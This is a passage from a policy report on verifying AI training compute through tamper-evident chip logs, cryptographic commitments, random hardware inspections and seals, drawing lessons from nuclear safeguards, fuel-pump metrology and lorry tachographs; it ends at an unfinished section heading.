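Because nobody can run a hash backwards, a developer that extracts the secret after 60 days can forge entries from number 8,641 onwards but cannot recreate the secrets behind the first 8,640. The regulator's server still has A_0, so it can calculate every secret and check the log.

Schneier and Kelsey also considered an attacker who deletes the entire file and claims that the log never started. In their scheme, the machine and the server exchange messages when a log opens, and the machine records a failed opening as well as a successful one. Machines can also record the latest hash from each other's chains in their own logs. If each accelerator did this with a few others every day, a developer would have to alter many chips' logs to change one chip's history.

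With this method, a regulator can calculate every secret, so it could also forge entries, and a developer facing a fine might accuse it of doing so. Digital signatures avoid this problem because the regulator needs only the public key to check entries. In an email that Travis H. quoted in *Interesting bit of a quote* (2006), Kelsey credited Jason Holt with extending the idea to signatures. Kelsey added that such logs work only if the machine is running as intended when it writes them. A developer that controls the chip on day 61 can choose what it logs from then on.

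Schneier and Kelsey recommend their method for machines that can contact the trusted server only occasionally. A machine with a fast and reliable connection can send the server each entry immediately. The developer's fleet would produce about 167 entries, or 33 kB, a second, so bandwidth is no obstacle. But a firm may not want an outside body to hold a record of everything its chips do, updated every ten minutes. Some secure data centres also have no outside connection.

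### Checking one entry in 1.3 billion

If the log stays with the developer, the regulator needs a way to check parts of it without copying all of it. With a plain hash chain, the regulator would have to go through every entry between two known points. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) uses a hash tree instead. The developer's server hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs. It repeats the pairing until one hash, the root, is left, so a change to any entry changes the root.

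In a tree of eight entries, the developer needs three hashes to prove that entry 3 is present: the hash of entry 4, the combined hash of entries 1 and 2, and the combined hash of entries 5 to 8. The regulator hashes entry 3, combines the result with each of these in turn, and checks that the final hash matches the root it already holds. Doubling the number of entries adds one hash to the proof. The developer's log has 1.3 billion entries, which is between 2^30 and 2^31, so a proof takes 31 hashes of 32 bytes each, or about 1 kB.

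For a log of 80 million events, Crosby and Wallach compare 800 MB of data from a hash chain with a 3 KB proof from their prototype. The prototype could add 1,750 events a second on one processor core, ten times as many as the developer's fleet would produce.

A second kind of proof compares the log at two different times. If the regulator kept last week's root, the developer can prove that today's log contains all of last week's entries, unchanged and in the same order, followed by new ones. This proof needs at most 32 hashes for a log of 1.3 billion entries, based on the upper limit given in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, 2021). That standard uses essentially the same tree for public logs of the certificates that websites use to prove their identity.

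### Witnesses outside the firm

A hash tree is useful only if somebody outside the firm holds the roots. The developer could send the regulator a newly signed root every ten minutes, or less than 5 kB of data a day. The developer could then delete entries without being detected only if it had written them since the last root.

With more than one checker, the developer could keep two logs. It might send one set of roots to the European Commission and another to a regulator in California, and each log would pass every test on its own. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that a dishonest log operator can show different versions of the log to different users, but they leave the remedy to other work. Crosby and Wallach propose that the checkers exchange the roots they receive, or that the log's operator publish each root publicly. Two different roots for the same moment, both signed by the developer,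 would be strong evidence in court because neither regulator could have forged the signatures.

The witness must also be independent of the developer. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) notes that Amazon's CloudTrail service protects cloud logs with hashes but requires users to trust Amazon as the operator, so it doesn't help in a dispute with Amazon. If a developer rents its accelerators, the cloud company is well placed to be the witness because its billing records already list the chip-hours each customer uses. Ansari rates such records as ready for use in monitoring, but they do not cover a developer with its own data centre.

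Designers sometimes leave outside storage of the log to others. The BioFirewall release puts the log and its checker under the same administrator, and *BioFirewall* acknowledges that this administrator could rewrite the log and recalculate the chain. The release provides a connection for an outside store but does not run one.

### Chips that stop logging

Signed logs don't help if a chip does work without recording it. *No Decision Without a Record* (2026) describes this gap in the control of software agents. Its solution is to allow an action only after the system has safely stored a record of it. An accelerator could follow the same rule by pausing after each entry until the regulator's server confirms receipt. But then a network failure or a fault at the regulator would stop a training run on 100,000 chips.

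Certificate Transparency is less strict. The log's operator signs a promise to add an entry within a fixed time, and auditors later check that the promise was kept. This is probably enough for a compliance-minded developer. The chips could keep working for a day without confirmation, and the regulator would investigate any that still lacked it after that.

If chips write entries even when idle, the log also provides the frequent "all OK" signal that Petrie and Aarne want from each accelerator. It is normal for a few chips in a large fleet to stop reporting, but *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* notes that many stopping at once would alert the authorities. If the developer reports that chips were lost, inspectors have to find out what happened to them.

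The regulator can also check that the chip-hours add up. In 90 days, 100,000 chips have 216 million hours available. The result might look like this:

| | Million chip-hours |
|---|---|
| Available to the fleet | 216 |
| In the log, busy or idle | 200 |
| Switched off, with repair or installation records | 9 |
| Unexplained | 7 |

At 40 per cent of peak speed, 7 million chip-hours are enough for about 10^25 operations. That is only a tenth of the reporting threshold, but a developer could use those extra operations to take a declared run of 9.2 × 10^25 over the threshold. The regulator also has to add up the gaps across quarters, because a developer could spread a secret run over several years. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes a similar calculation and warns that an owner might run chips faster than their rated speed to get more work out of each logged hour.

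An outside measurement can test whether logged work matches what the chips did. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) examines a method in which the verifier records the pattern of electric current that each permitted type of work produces, then watches for current that fits none of these patterns. The paper lists several uncertainties, including how long the patterns stay stable and how often a verifier should investigate an alarm.

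Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), an early proposal for monitoring training through chips, proposes treating a developer's refusal to hand over its log as a sign of guilt, as in a financial audit. A legal duty to keep the log complete would make this easier to enforce, since the regulator would not have to prove what the missing entries contained.

### Proving a total without showing the parts

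The regulator may need only the total for each run, but a ten-minute log would reveal when the developer trains and how it divides its chips between projects. O'Gara and colleagues warn that even the fear of leaks could make developers race harder. Commitments can reduce this problem. A commitment is a number that fixes a value without revealing it, and the developer can later reveal the value and prove that it matches.

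The hash of an operation count would be a poor commitment on its own, because the regulator could try every plausible count until one matched. The chip therefore mixes in a secret random number. In a standard method called a Pedersen commitment, a chip that has counted v units of work picks a random r and calculates

C = g^v × h^r, keeping only the remainder after division by p

where g, h and p are public. When the regulator multiplies several commitments together, the result is a commitment to the sum of their values. This example uses g = 2, h = 3 and p = 23:

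| | v | r | Commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip 1 | 2 | 3 | 108 → 16 |
| Chip 2 | 3 | 4 | 648 → 4 |
| Commitments multiplied | | | 64 → 18 |
| Totals that the developer discloses | 5 | 7 | 69,984 → 18 |

The last two rows agree, so the regulator knows that the two chips did 5 units of work in total, but not how much each did. Real systems use a value of p that is hundreds of digits long and choose g and h so that nobody knows how they are related. Each chip has to calculate and sign its own commitment, because otherwise the developer could commit to false figures.

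Zero-knowledge proofs can go further and prove statements about a calculation without revealing anything else about it. But IFP's *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* calls software-only proofs "egregiously expensive" for AI, and *OVIG* (2026) likewise finds that current proof systems add too much overhead for routine training of large models. Records from trusted hardware add much less overhead, but *OVIG* cautions that they are only as reliable as the hardware is secure.

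### Which operations belong to which run

The reporting rule applies to single runs. The whole fleet can perform 3.1 × 10^26 operations in 90 days. The developer could report that total truthfully but claim it came from four separate runs of 7.8 × 10^25 operations each.

Petrie and Aarne describe a way to count the operations behind each result. A device on every accelerator's network connection keeps a list of the accelerators whose work could have influenced the data it holds, with an operation count for each. It sends the list ahead of any data, and the receiving device adds new names and keeps the higher count when an accelerator is on both lists. Keeping separate counts prevents double counting. If one chip does 2,000 operations, a second adds 1,000 and the result returns to the first, a single running total would reach 5,000 instead of 3,000. When the finished model leaves the cluster,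 a signed certificate goes with it. The list takes about 30 MB for a million accelerators, so the developer's list would take about 3 MB.

The developer could still save a half-trained model, bring it back disguised as new training data and restart the operation count from zero. Petrie and Aarne suggest having an auditor vouch for outside data, or making the developer register the data's hash and wait before using it. If each run had to stop at 10^26 operations and the wait was three months, reaching 10^27 would take at least 30 months.

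### Snapshots for later audits

A log can also record evidence of what the chips were training. In Shavit's proposal, the firmware interrupts the chip at random moments and hashes the part of the model in the chip's memory. It stores the hash where only the firmware can write, and the developer keeps a full copy of the hashed data. An inspector can later ask for the copy and check it against the hash. If the moments weren't random, the developer could swap in a harmless model just before each hash was taken.

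The developer also keeps a transcript of the run, with its data, settings and intermediate versions of the model. The two sides can repeat parts of the training to test whether the transcript leads to the snapshot. Storage could be expensive for the developer. If each chip saved a snapshot every ten days, the rate Shavit uses as an example, the fleet would produce 900,000 in 90 days. These would take up 72 million GB if each filled an H100's 80 GB of memory, although a snapshot of the model alone would usually be smaller.

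Shavit also identifies two unsolved problems. Different programs keep the AI model in different parts of memory, so the firmware has to find it. The same chips can also run climate simulations, which have no AI model to record. Until there is a reliable way to distinguish these simulations from programs that do have one, *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* would exempt some chips, and the guarantee would cover only the rest.

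Petrie and Aarne's option for transparent logging and auditing builds on this scheme by letting the log include other details, such as the small programs the chip ran and its network traffic. They consider this relatively simple to build, but manual audits could take skilled engineers a long time and would expose sensitive material to the auditors. The log could instead stay on site and be opened only after an incident, like an aircraft's black box, or regulators could get access after a delay, when the secrets are worth less.

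Logs quickly become unwieldy as they record more detail. Petrie and Aarne estimate that describing every small program would produce 10 KB a second per accelerator. For 100,000 accelerators, that is 1 GB a second, or 30,000 times as much data as the ten-minute entries produce.

### Workload certificates

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes having the chips check the developer's description of a job while the job runs. When the developer loads a job, it declares whether the job is training or everyday use, and where the model and data will sit in memory. Trusted system software compares the declaration with the code and data, then issues a signed workload certificate. Checking only the final output would not be enough, because a developer could hide a trained model inside a harmless-looking file. To protect trade secrets, the regulator could run its tests inside the chips'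 protected mode and receive only a few bits in reply, such as a yes or no.

A developer might still hide a certificate for an unwelcome run. The study offers four remedies, which a regulator could combine:

- The chip keeps a secure count of the certificates it has issued and reports it, with a nonce, on request.
- The chip keeps the certificates in memory and proves that it has had power without a break.
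- Each certificate states the chip-hours behind it, so that the developer can account for its fleet only by handing over all of them.
- The chip limits its own functions if it does not receive confirmation that its certificates have arrived.

The last of these is a form of enforcement, which a tamper-evident system doesn't need. All four also depend on secure boot. A developer might run altered software on some of the chips in a cluster, so the study suggests that each chip check its neighbours before exchanging data with them.

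### What engineers have built

The logging methods are mature. Website certificate logs use hash trees, and *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (2025) presents Nitro, a fast logging system with changing keys that resists attempts to shorten logs or reuse old entries. Some tools also sign records of AI training. *AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a working prototype that records hashes during a training job and signs the result, so others can check which data and settings went into a model. The prototype handles fairly simple models and signs everything with one key belonging to the platform, so a regulator would have to trust whoever runs the platform. In the example, that would be the developer.

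The parts that connect a log to the chip are much less advanced. According to the 2025 study of international agreements, many of the technologies it covers do not yet exist or have not faced serious attack. In September 2026, *Beyond Training* found no company selling hardware-backed certificates for individual model outputs, although Anthropic and Google sign some of their models' intermediate reasoning. Ansari found no working prototype of an on-chip operation meter built for governance. For near-term domestic rules, he suggests adapting the counters already in accelerators, provided that the firms cooperate. He considers this the cheapest approach but the weakest against a determined cheat.

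## Inspections and how many chips they must check

Seals, enclosures and signed logs leave their evidence in the developer's own building, so they deter tampering only if an inspector might come and find it. Checking all 100,000 accelerators would take too long, but a large hidden run needs many of them, so an inspector who examines a few at random has a good chance of picking one that took part. Shavit developed this idea for AI chips in his 2023 paper *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* He accepts that an owner with unlimited access can defeat a chip's signed firmware and attestation. Most such attacks damage the chip, however, and he argues that the owner would find it hard to hide the damage from a later inspection.

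### From the register to the follow-up

An inspection starts with a register of every chip the developer owns, which lists each chip's serial number, its server and a photograph of the server's seal. The regulator should compile it from the manufacturers' sales records, because a developer compiling it could leave chips out. Shavit considers this practical for new chips, since only a few companies make them. He adds that hundreds of thousands were already in use by 2023 and governments may be unable to locate some of those.

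The inspector then draws serial numbers from the register at random. The developer may suspect that the draw is a pretext for looking at a particular project, so the two sides can use a commitment that prevents either from steering the result. The regulator picks a long random number and sends the developer its hash. The developer replies with a number of its own, the regulator reveals its number, and a public formula turns the two into a list of chips.

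The draw that decides which servers to check should happen after the inspector has arrived. Suppose the developer has opened 4,000 servers and left the seals torn. At the median speed of the Los Alamos tests, one practised person could replace all 4,000 seals in 48 hours, and ten people could do it in under five. A week's notice would give the developer more than enough time. If it learns only minutes beforehand which servers the inspector will check, it has to keep every seal in order all the time.

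At each server, the inspector compares the seal with its photograph and then makes three checks that Shavit describes. The inspector first checks the serial number, which manufacturers often burn into the chip, to confirm that this is the right chip and that the developer has not secretly resold it. The inspector then reads the chip's log and examines the parts that protect the logging firmware for signs of physical interference. The inspection can happen on site, or the developer can remove the server's storage drives and send the server to a neutral location. A firm that does not want inspectors in its data centre may prefer to send it, although this also takes the server's other accelerators out of use.

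If the inspector finds something wrong, they photograph it, keep the server under guard, and select more chips from the same rack to check. The developer should have its own photographs and the right to an independent laboratory examination, since it may have to contest the finding in court.

### How many chips to check

Suppose the developer has altered k of its N chips and the inspector checks n of them. One check misses the altered chips with probability 1 − k/N, so the chance of finding at least one is

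P = 1 − (1 − k/N)^n

The formula slightly understates the chance, because a real inspector would not check the same chip twice. Shavit expects one inspector to verify at least 1,000 chips a year, or about four each working day. For N = 100,000 and a 95 per cent chance of success, that gives:

| Altered chips | Share of fleet | Checks needed | Work for one inspector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 per cent | 29 | 7 working days |
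| 1,000 | 1 per cent | About 300 | 15 weeks |
| 100 | 0.1 per cent | About 3,000 | 3 years |

The number of chips inspectors must check is roughly three divided by the share that have been altered. The size of the fleet hardly affects this number, so finding a 1 per cent share among a million chips would take about 300 checks.

Inspectors have to spread their checks over different servers, so ten checks require ten servers. A developer that opens a server will probably alter all eight accelerators inside, so checking all eight reveals little more than checking one.

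### How many chips a hidden run would need

A training run above the reporting threshold needs far more than a hundred chips. An H100 at 40 per cent of its peak performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, or 3.1 × 10^21 in 90 days, so a hidden run of 10^26 operations would occupy about 32,000 of them for that long, nearly a third of the fleet. If the developer has to alter each of those chips physically, inspecting ten chips picked at random from the fleet will find at least one altered chip with about 98 per cent probability.

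Faster chips make the inspector's job harder because fewer of them can do the same work. In one estimate, Shavit assumes a chip with three times the H100's peak speed, roughly the class of accelerator now on sale. The developer may also need to hide only part of a run. If it reports a run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations as 9 × 10^25, it hides 3 × 10^25. The table assumes 90 days of work at 40 per cent of peak speed.

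| What the developer hides | Accelerator | Altered chips | Chance that ten checks find one | Checks for 95 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 operations | H100 | 32,000 | 98 per cent | 8 |
| 10^26 operations | Three times as fast | 10,700 | 68 per cent | 27 |
| 3 × 10^25 operations | H100 | 9,600 | 64 per cent | 30 |
| 3 × 10^25 operations | Three times as fast | 3,200 | 28 per cent | 92 |

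Even the hardest of these cases needs fewer than 100 checks a quarter, which one inspector could do in about five weeks. Inspectors can therefore have a high chance of catching a firm that has to open its servers to cheat, with very modest inspection work.

Slowing the run down would not help the developer much. Over a year, a hidden run of 10^26 operations needs only about 7,900 H100s, but an inspector who makes ten checks a quarter would make 40 checks in that time and have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one of them. Similarly, in Shavit's model, a longer run raises the chance of escape by less than 5 per cent.

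His own formula has the same form but multiplies k/N by 0.95. He relies on memory snapshots, and a chip that saves one every ten days on average has about a 95 per cent chance of saving at least one in 30 days. For 100,000 H100s and a year-long run of 1.27 × 10^26 operations, he finds that 60 checks a year are enough to catch the run within 30 days with 90 per cent probability. He assumes the chips run at peak speed, which makes the developer's task easier than it would be in practice.

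Unlike a broken seal, a snapshot taken early in a training run, before the run crosses the limit, does not prove an offence. Shavit therefore guarantees detection only for runs at least twice as large as the limit. A regulator could compensate by testing for runs of half the limit.

Several firms could also share a hidden training run. If four developers had 100,000 H100s each and every one contributed 8,000 altered chips, ten checks at one developer would find an altered chip 57 per cent of the time. Ten checks at each of the four would find one 96 per cent of the time, which supports Shavit's suggestion to treat all owners as one large owner. For ten million of the faster chips worldwide and runs of 10^25 operations, he estimated that inspections would take 232,000 checks a year and about 232 inspectors. The IAEA had 280 inspectors at the time.

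### Cheating that leaves the hardware alone

These calculations fail if the developer exploits a firmware flaw shared by all the chips without opening a server. The number of physically altered chips, k, is then zero, so an inspector could examine all 12,500 seals without finding anything.

An inspector can read the altered firmware directly from a chip if it is still installed when they arrive. Since thousands of chips carry the same file, checking a few would probably be enough. A careful developer would restore the approved version before the inspection, which is why Shavit suggests making chips attest to their firmware well beforehand. Both checks could miss a flaw that the developer exploits only after start-up, and the regulator would then depend on outside evidence such as power readings and reports from staff.

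### Missed tampering and accidental damage

Inspectors also make mistakes. If an inspector recognises an altered chip with probability d, the formula becomes

P = 1 − (1 − d × k/N)^n

With d = 0.5, finding a 1 per cent share takes about 600 checks instead of 300. The chance that ten checks detect the hidden run on 32,000 H100s falls from 98 to 83 per cent.

Extra checks make up for careless inspectors, but not for forged seals that no inspector can tell from real ones. If every altered server has such a seal, the chance d that a check of an altered server detects the tampering is close to zero, and 3,000 checks are little more likely to find tampering than ten. The regulator can measure d by having its own staff secretly replace some seals before a visit. If the inspectors notice 16 of 20 replacements, d is about 0.8. If they notice only two, the regulator needs to improve the seals before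 adding inspectors.

Inspectors can also make the opposite error and mistake an accident for cheating. If 2 per cent of seals break innocently, through heat, age or a clumsy repair, an inspector who makes 300 checks will find about six broken seals even if nobody has cheated. If the developer has also altered 1 per cent of its servers, the inspector will find about nine. But accidents alone would produce nine or more in roughly one inspection out of seven, so finding nine is weak evidence of cheating.

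A large hidden run is much easier to distinguish from accidental damage. If a third of the servers have been altered, an inspection of ten servers finds about three broken seals. Accidents alone would break three or more of the ten seals in fewer than one in 1,000 inspections.

For smaller numbers, the inspector needs further evidence about each seal. Six of the nine broken seals probably broke by accident, so the odds of tampering for any one of them are 1 to 2. Suppose an unexplained gap in the chip's log accompanies 80 per cent of tampering but only 5 per cent of accidents. Such a gap is 16 times more likely after tampering than after an accident, so finding one raises the odds of tampering to 8 to 1. These percentages are illustrative, and a regulator would have to measure the real ones.

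Other records can also help show whether a seal broke by accident. A repair report supports an innocent explanation if the developer filed it before the draw, but is worth little if it was written afterwards. Accidental breaks also tend to vary with the age of the seal and the temperature of the room. Broken seals are harder to explain as accidents if they are on a group of servers that share a fast network and were all opened during one technician's shifts. If doubt remains, a laboratory can look for marks on the circuit board and around the chip. Emails and interviews may prove intent by showing who ordered the work.

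Camera recordings can show who opened a server, if they still exist. An inspector who checks ten servers a quarter would take about 300 years to check 12,500, so a seal found broken could have been broken at any time since it was fitted. If seals are replaced every year, the regulator would need at least a year of recordings. The chip's log can narrow the search by recording when the server lost power, so the inspector watches an hour of video instead of months. Any camera failure during that hour would also need an explanation.

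### Chips that nobody can produce

Sometimes the inspector will draw a chip that the developer says it has lost. Unexplained losses have to count against the developer, so it should have to register any losses before the draw. Any chip found missing after that should count as a failed check until the developer accounts for it.

A dishonest developer could also use chips it had written off earlier for a slower training run. About 2,600 H100s running at 40 per cent of peak speed could complete 10^26 operations in three years. A fleet with 8,000 faults a year might scrap thousands of accelerators in that time, and the developer could keep any that still worked in another building. Random checks of the registered fleet would never find them. The regulator could require a manufacturer's receipt for each returned chip, or send somebody to watch its destruction. The developer would gain less from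 such a run than from a fast one, because rivals would have had three years to move ahead.

### Who chooses the inspector

An inspector whom the developer chooses and pays has a reason to overlook a torn seal. Researchers have measured this conflict of interest in other industries. The regulator can avoid it by assigning inspectors from an approved pool, paying them from a fee on all developers, and rotating them regularly. A developer can fairly object to an inspector who used to work for a competitor, but if it could object without giving reasons, it could keep refusing inspectors until it got a lenient one.

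Government inspectors avoid the commercial conflict of interest but may face political pressure when the firm matters to the state. Having two inspectors from different bodies sign each finding would make it harder for either inspector to suppress a finding.

### Lessons from nuclear inspections

The closest precedent for counting and checking dangerous equipment is nuclear arms control. Under nuclear non-proliferation treaties, states declare how much nuclear material they have and where it is, and international inspectors verify these declarations with measurements and surveillance. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found no known major failure in the strongest inspection systems. This record offers limited reassurance because he counts at most a few known attempts at serious violations, and it would not include any that went undiscovered.

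Chip regulators can learn from early nuclear inspections, which concentrated on the facilities that states had declared and repeatedly missed secret ones. After Iraq came close to building nuclear weapons despite inspections, governments greatly strengthened the rules. Inspectors now also receive tips from intelligence agencies and investigate suspect sites. Sampling only a developer's registered chips would repeat the early mistake, so regulators also need purchase records, tips from staff and the legal power to enter undeclared buildings.

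Baker also notes that each of the strongest systems grew out of a weaker one. Inspectors checked research reactors before they covered all of a state's nuclear facilities, and the United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones. For AI chips, he recommends starting with a limited system whose legal powers can expand quickly. Ten checks a quarter at a few large data centres would be enough to start, and would show how often seals break without tampering.

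Secrecy need not prevent inspections. Nearly all states disclosed where their nuclear energy facilities were, and the two superpowers shared the locations of their weapon bases. Shavit points out that Russia let American inspectors make random checks of its missiles in return for assurance that the United States was keeping to the same limits. Baker roughly estimates that the direct cost of inspecting AI data centres would be no higher than what states accepted for nuclear material, but he cautions that states probably care less about AI security and may be willing to spend less on it. A national regulator would not need to negotiate a treaty, because it can inspect domestic firms under ordinary law.

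### The Chip Security Act

The United States may soon have a law that provides for physical audits of AI chips, although its purpose is to stop smuggling. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the Chip Security Act in March 2026. On 3 December, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee endorsed the chip measures that members wanted in the annual defence bill (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that this was the last approval the measures needed to join the bill. As of 4 December, the bill's final text was not yet available and Congress had not passed it, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

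One detailed version is Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which he offered in June. It would require exported AI chips to have a "chip security mechanism" that can show whether somebody has diverted them to a forbidden destination. Despite the name, the mechanism need not be in the chip. The options include:

- regular audits or inventories at the customer's approved site
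- regular statements by a trusted company, usually American, that it controls the chips and can account for them all
- signals between a chip and a trusted server that show roughly where the chip is
- other physical security measures

The Commerce Department would choose among these, and it could keep a record of each exported chip's location and user, similar to the register an inspector needs. The March version required reports of evidence of tampering, including attempts to disable or deceive the mechanism, but the June wording lets the department decide whether to require them.

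Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the audits are optional and only "periodic", and argues that a site that knows the date can move incriminating equipment before the auditors arrive. Rehman has no legal training, but the sampling calculation depends on whether sites can do this. The June wording would allow the department to make audits random but would not require it to.

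The industry objects mainly to location tracking. In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia staff told him privately, but never in writing, that they could implement them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

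Nvidia has since moved towards tracking on its own initiative. On 30 November it said it would require neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, as Martin reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026). It gave no start date. The best location accuracy is about 20 miles, according to the CSET estimate in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds* (2026). That may be enough to show that a chip has left Malaysia, but location data cannot show whether somebody has opened the server.

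The Act would do little for the reporting rule in the example. Huizenga's text expressly excludes chips inside the United States, and its audits are meant to find missing chips rather than unreported training runs. It also does not direct the department to require a kill switch, or a location mechanism that needs hardware changes. One provision could still help a domestic regulator: the department would have two years to assess methods of preventing tampering and estimate the cost of defeating them on a large scale.

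## How seals and records have worked in other regulated industries

Petrol stations, hauliers and power companies own instruments whose readings determine what they must pay or report, and each could gain by falsifying those readings. Governments have for decades relied on seals and tamper records to prevent this, and some publish what their inspectors find. Most firms comply most of the time. Serious cheating has tended to emerge when somebody compared the instrument's readings with an independent measurement.

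### Scales and fuel pumps

A petrol station could make money from pumps that deliver slightly less fuel than they display. European law deals with this partly through tamper evidence. *Directive 2014/32/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014), known as the Measuring Instruments Directive, covers fuel pumps, electricity meters and other instruments. Manufacturers must make it possible to secure hardware that affects the measurement, and the security measures must "provide for evidence of an intervention". For software, that evidence must remain available for a reasonable time, and the instrument must make it easy to identify the software it is running. Firmware measurement similarly identifies the firmware running on an accelerator.

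The directive also requires some resistance to tampering. Instruments must have no feature likely to make fraud easier, and they must protect stored measurements adequately against deliberate corruption.

Under American rules, the evidence required depends on how easily a device can be accessed. NIST's *Section 3.30. Liquid-Measuring Devices* (2025), part of the handbook that weights-and-measures officials use, divides fuel pumps into three categories. The last column gives the nearest equivalent for an accelerator.

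| How somebody can change the settings | Evidence required | On an accelerator |
|---|---|---|
| Only at the pump | A physical seal or two event counters | A numbered seal on the server |
| Remotely, once hardware on site allows it | A seal or event counters on that hardware | A sealed switch that enables updates |
| Remotely, with a password or no restriction | A log of every change | A signed log of firmware and settings |

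The pump has one event counter for calibration and another for configuration. Each goes up by one whenever somebody changes a setting it covers, so an inspector can compare the count with the one from the last visit. The log must also record the date and time of each change, the setting and its new value. It must have room for ten times as many records as the pump has protected settings, up to a maximum of 1,000 records, so a pump with 30 protected settings needs room for 300.

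The developer in the running example can update the firmware on 100,000 accelerators over a network. That would put the accelerators in the standard's last category, for which a seal on the lid would not be enough.

Canadian government data obtained by CBC showed that 6 per cent of the fuel pumps tested over two and a half years were inaccurate, according to Canada Moto Guide's *Pain at the pumps* (2011). About two-thirds of the errors left the customer with too little fuel. A speaker in the June 2010 parliamentary record (openparliament.ca, 2010) valued the missing petrol at about $20 million.

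The direction of the errors gives a rough idea of how much cheating there might have been. About 4 per cent of pumps gave too little and 2 per cent gave too much. If wear is equally likely to push a pump either way, it explains 2 per cent on each side and leaves unexplained the other 2 per cent that gave too little. Some of the owners of those pumps may have cheated, but others may have been slower to repair a pump that earned them money. A chip regulator could apply the same test, because honest mistakes in counting operations should not nearly all make training runs look smaller.

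In August 2014, Canada introduced compulsory re-inspections for eight trades, higher fines and a new kind of administrative penalty. An evaluation by the country's industry department, ISED, found that re-inspections in those trades rose from 23,000 in 2013–14 to more than 110,000 in 2018–19. Compliance averaged 94.3 per cent in those trades and was as low as 53.5 per cent in some trades without compulsory re-inspection. The two groups use different instruments, so inspections may explain only part of the gap. In 2025, inspectors checked 135,771 devices at petrol stations and found 97 per cent compliant, according to Measurement Canada's *Device inspections and measurement compliance rates*. The failure rate had halved since the CBC report, although these figures measure accuracy and do not separate fraud from wear.

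Canada achieved this with few penalties. An owner normally gets 14 days to fix an inaccurate device, and Measurement Canada can take it out of service if the owner ignores the notice or the error is large. In 2025, the agency sent 1,268 warning letters across all trades and issued 54 monetary penalties to owners who still did not act. It issued only three in 2024. ISED judged that education and warnings had been effective, and that people generally saw the penalties as a deterrent even though they were rare.

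This lenient approach suits errors that cost each customer a few cents and are often accidental. It would suit the reporting rule for AI training less well, because 14 days is about half the time the developer's whole fleet needs to reach 10^26 operations.

Brazil has had more trouble with deliberate fraud. In 2024, inspectors in the state of Rio Grande do Norte found irregularities in 5.2 per cent of fuel pumps and 7.1 per cent of scales, according to JOLRN's *Ipem RN fiscalizou 32 mil instrumentos em 2024* (2025). Electronic fraud grew as pumps became electronic, and an official quoted in O Taboanense's *Bombas de combustíveis terão certificação digital a partir de dezembro* said this had shown that the old requirements were inadequate for the new pumps.

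To prove such a fraud, inspectors had to seize the pump's circuit boards and send them to a laboratory, which could take weeks, according to J1 Diário. New pumps sign their readings digitally, so an inspector or a customer can check the signature with a phone in minutes. A valid signature shows that the figure on the display came from the meter, but the meter could still be wrong.

Brazil's switch to a new type of fuel pump will take years. Under the *Novo RTM*, a regulation from the national measurement agency, Inmetro, pumps of the old type made between 2019 and 2022 can pass their last official check as late as 2033. AI developers keep accelerators for much less time, so a new chip requirement would spread through their data centres faster.

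### Tachographs in lorries

A tachograph records when a lorry is moving, how fast it goes and when its driver rests. EU rules generally limit driving to nine hours a day and require a 45-minute break after four and a half hours. A haulier that hides some of its drivers' hours can deliver sooner and undercut its competitors.

The tachograph is designed to record signs of interference. *Regulation (EU) No 165/2014 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014) distinguishes an "event", an abnormal operation that may result from attempted fraud, from a "fault", which may result from a malfunction. At periodic inspections, a workshop checks that the tachograph works, that its settings match the vehicle and that nobody has attached a manipulation device. Accelerators could use similar labels. Currently, a GPU with a repaired memory channel and one with altered firmware can both cause an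 attestation mismatch, and the regulator has to work out the cause.

Officers must also check at least 3 per cent of all the days that drivers work. The European Commission's figures for 2021 and 2022 appear in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2024)405* (2024):

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Working days checked | 111.7 million, or 4.7 per cent |
| Offences found | About 3.03 million |
| Offences per 100 days checked at the roadside | 2.11 |
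| Offences per 100 days checked at company premises | 3.81 |
| Share of offences involving recording equipment | 12 per cent |

The last row implies about 360,000 equipment offences, or one for about every 300 days checked. The Commission does not say how many were deliberate. The category may include worn or wrongly fitted devices, and it would not include manipulation done well enough to escape detection. Two European Parliament summaries of earlier Commission reports do mention manipulation. One says that it had risen relative to other roadside offences, and the other describes a notable increase and calls for better-trained officers.

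Better evidence does little good if fewer people can read it. According to the European Commission's *Social rules in road transport* (2024), the number of officers trained to analyse digital tachographs fell from 20,058 in 2019–20 to 17,081 in 2021–22, and their stock of analysis equipment fell by more than a third. Six countries checked less than the required 3 per cent of working days. Malta checked 0.5 per cent, while Romania checked 21.3 per cent.

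Each country sets its own fines. A haulier that uses a device to falsify records can also lose its licence, which threatens an established firm much more than a fine does. EU countries are supposed to rate firms by the number and seriousness of their offences so that officers can concentrate on the worst, according to a European Commission regulation. Since May 2024, a country that detects a tachograph offence has been able to prosecute it even if it happened in another member state (European Parliament, *Minimum requirements on minimum breaks and daily and weekly rest periods*).

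Office checks find more offences per day examined, and the Commission considers them more efficient than roadside checks. This may be partly because officers choose suspicious firms to visit. They can also compare weeks of records with delivery notes and fuel receipts, which is difficult at the roadside. An inspector of AI chips would want time to examine the developer's logs and invoices as well as its servers.

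### Emissions monitors at power stations

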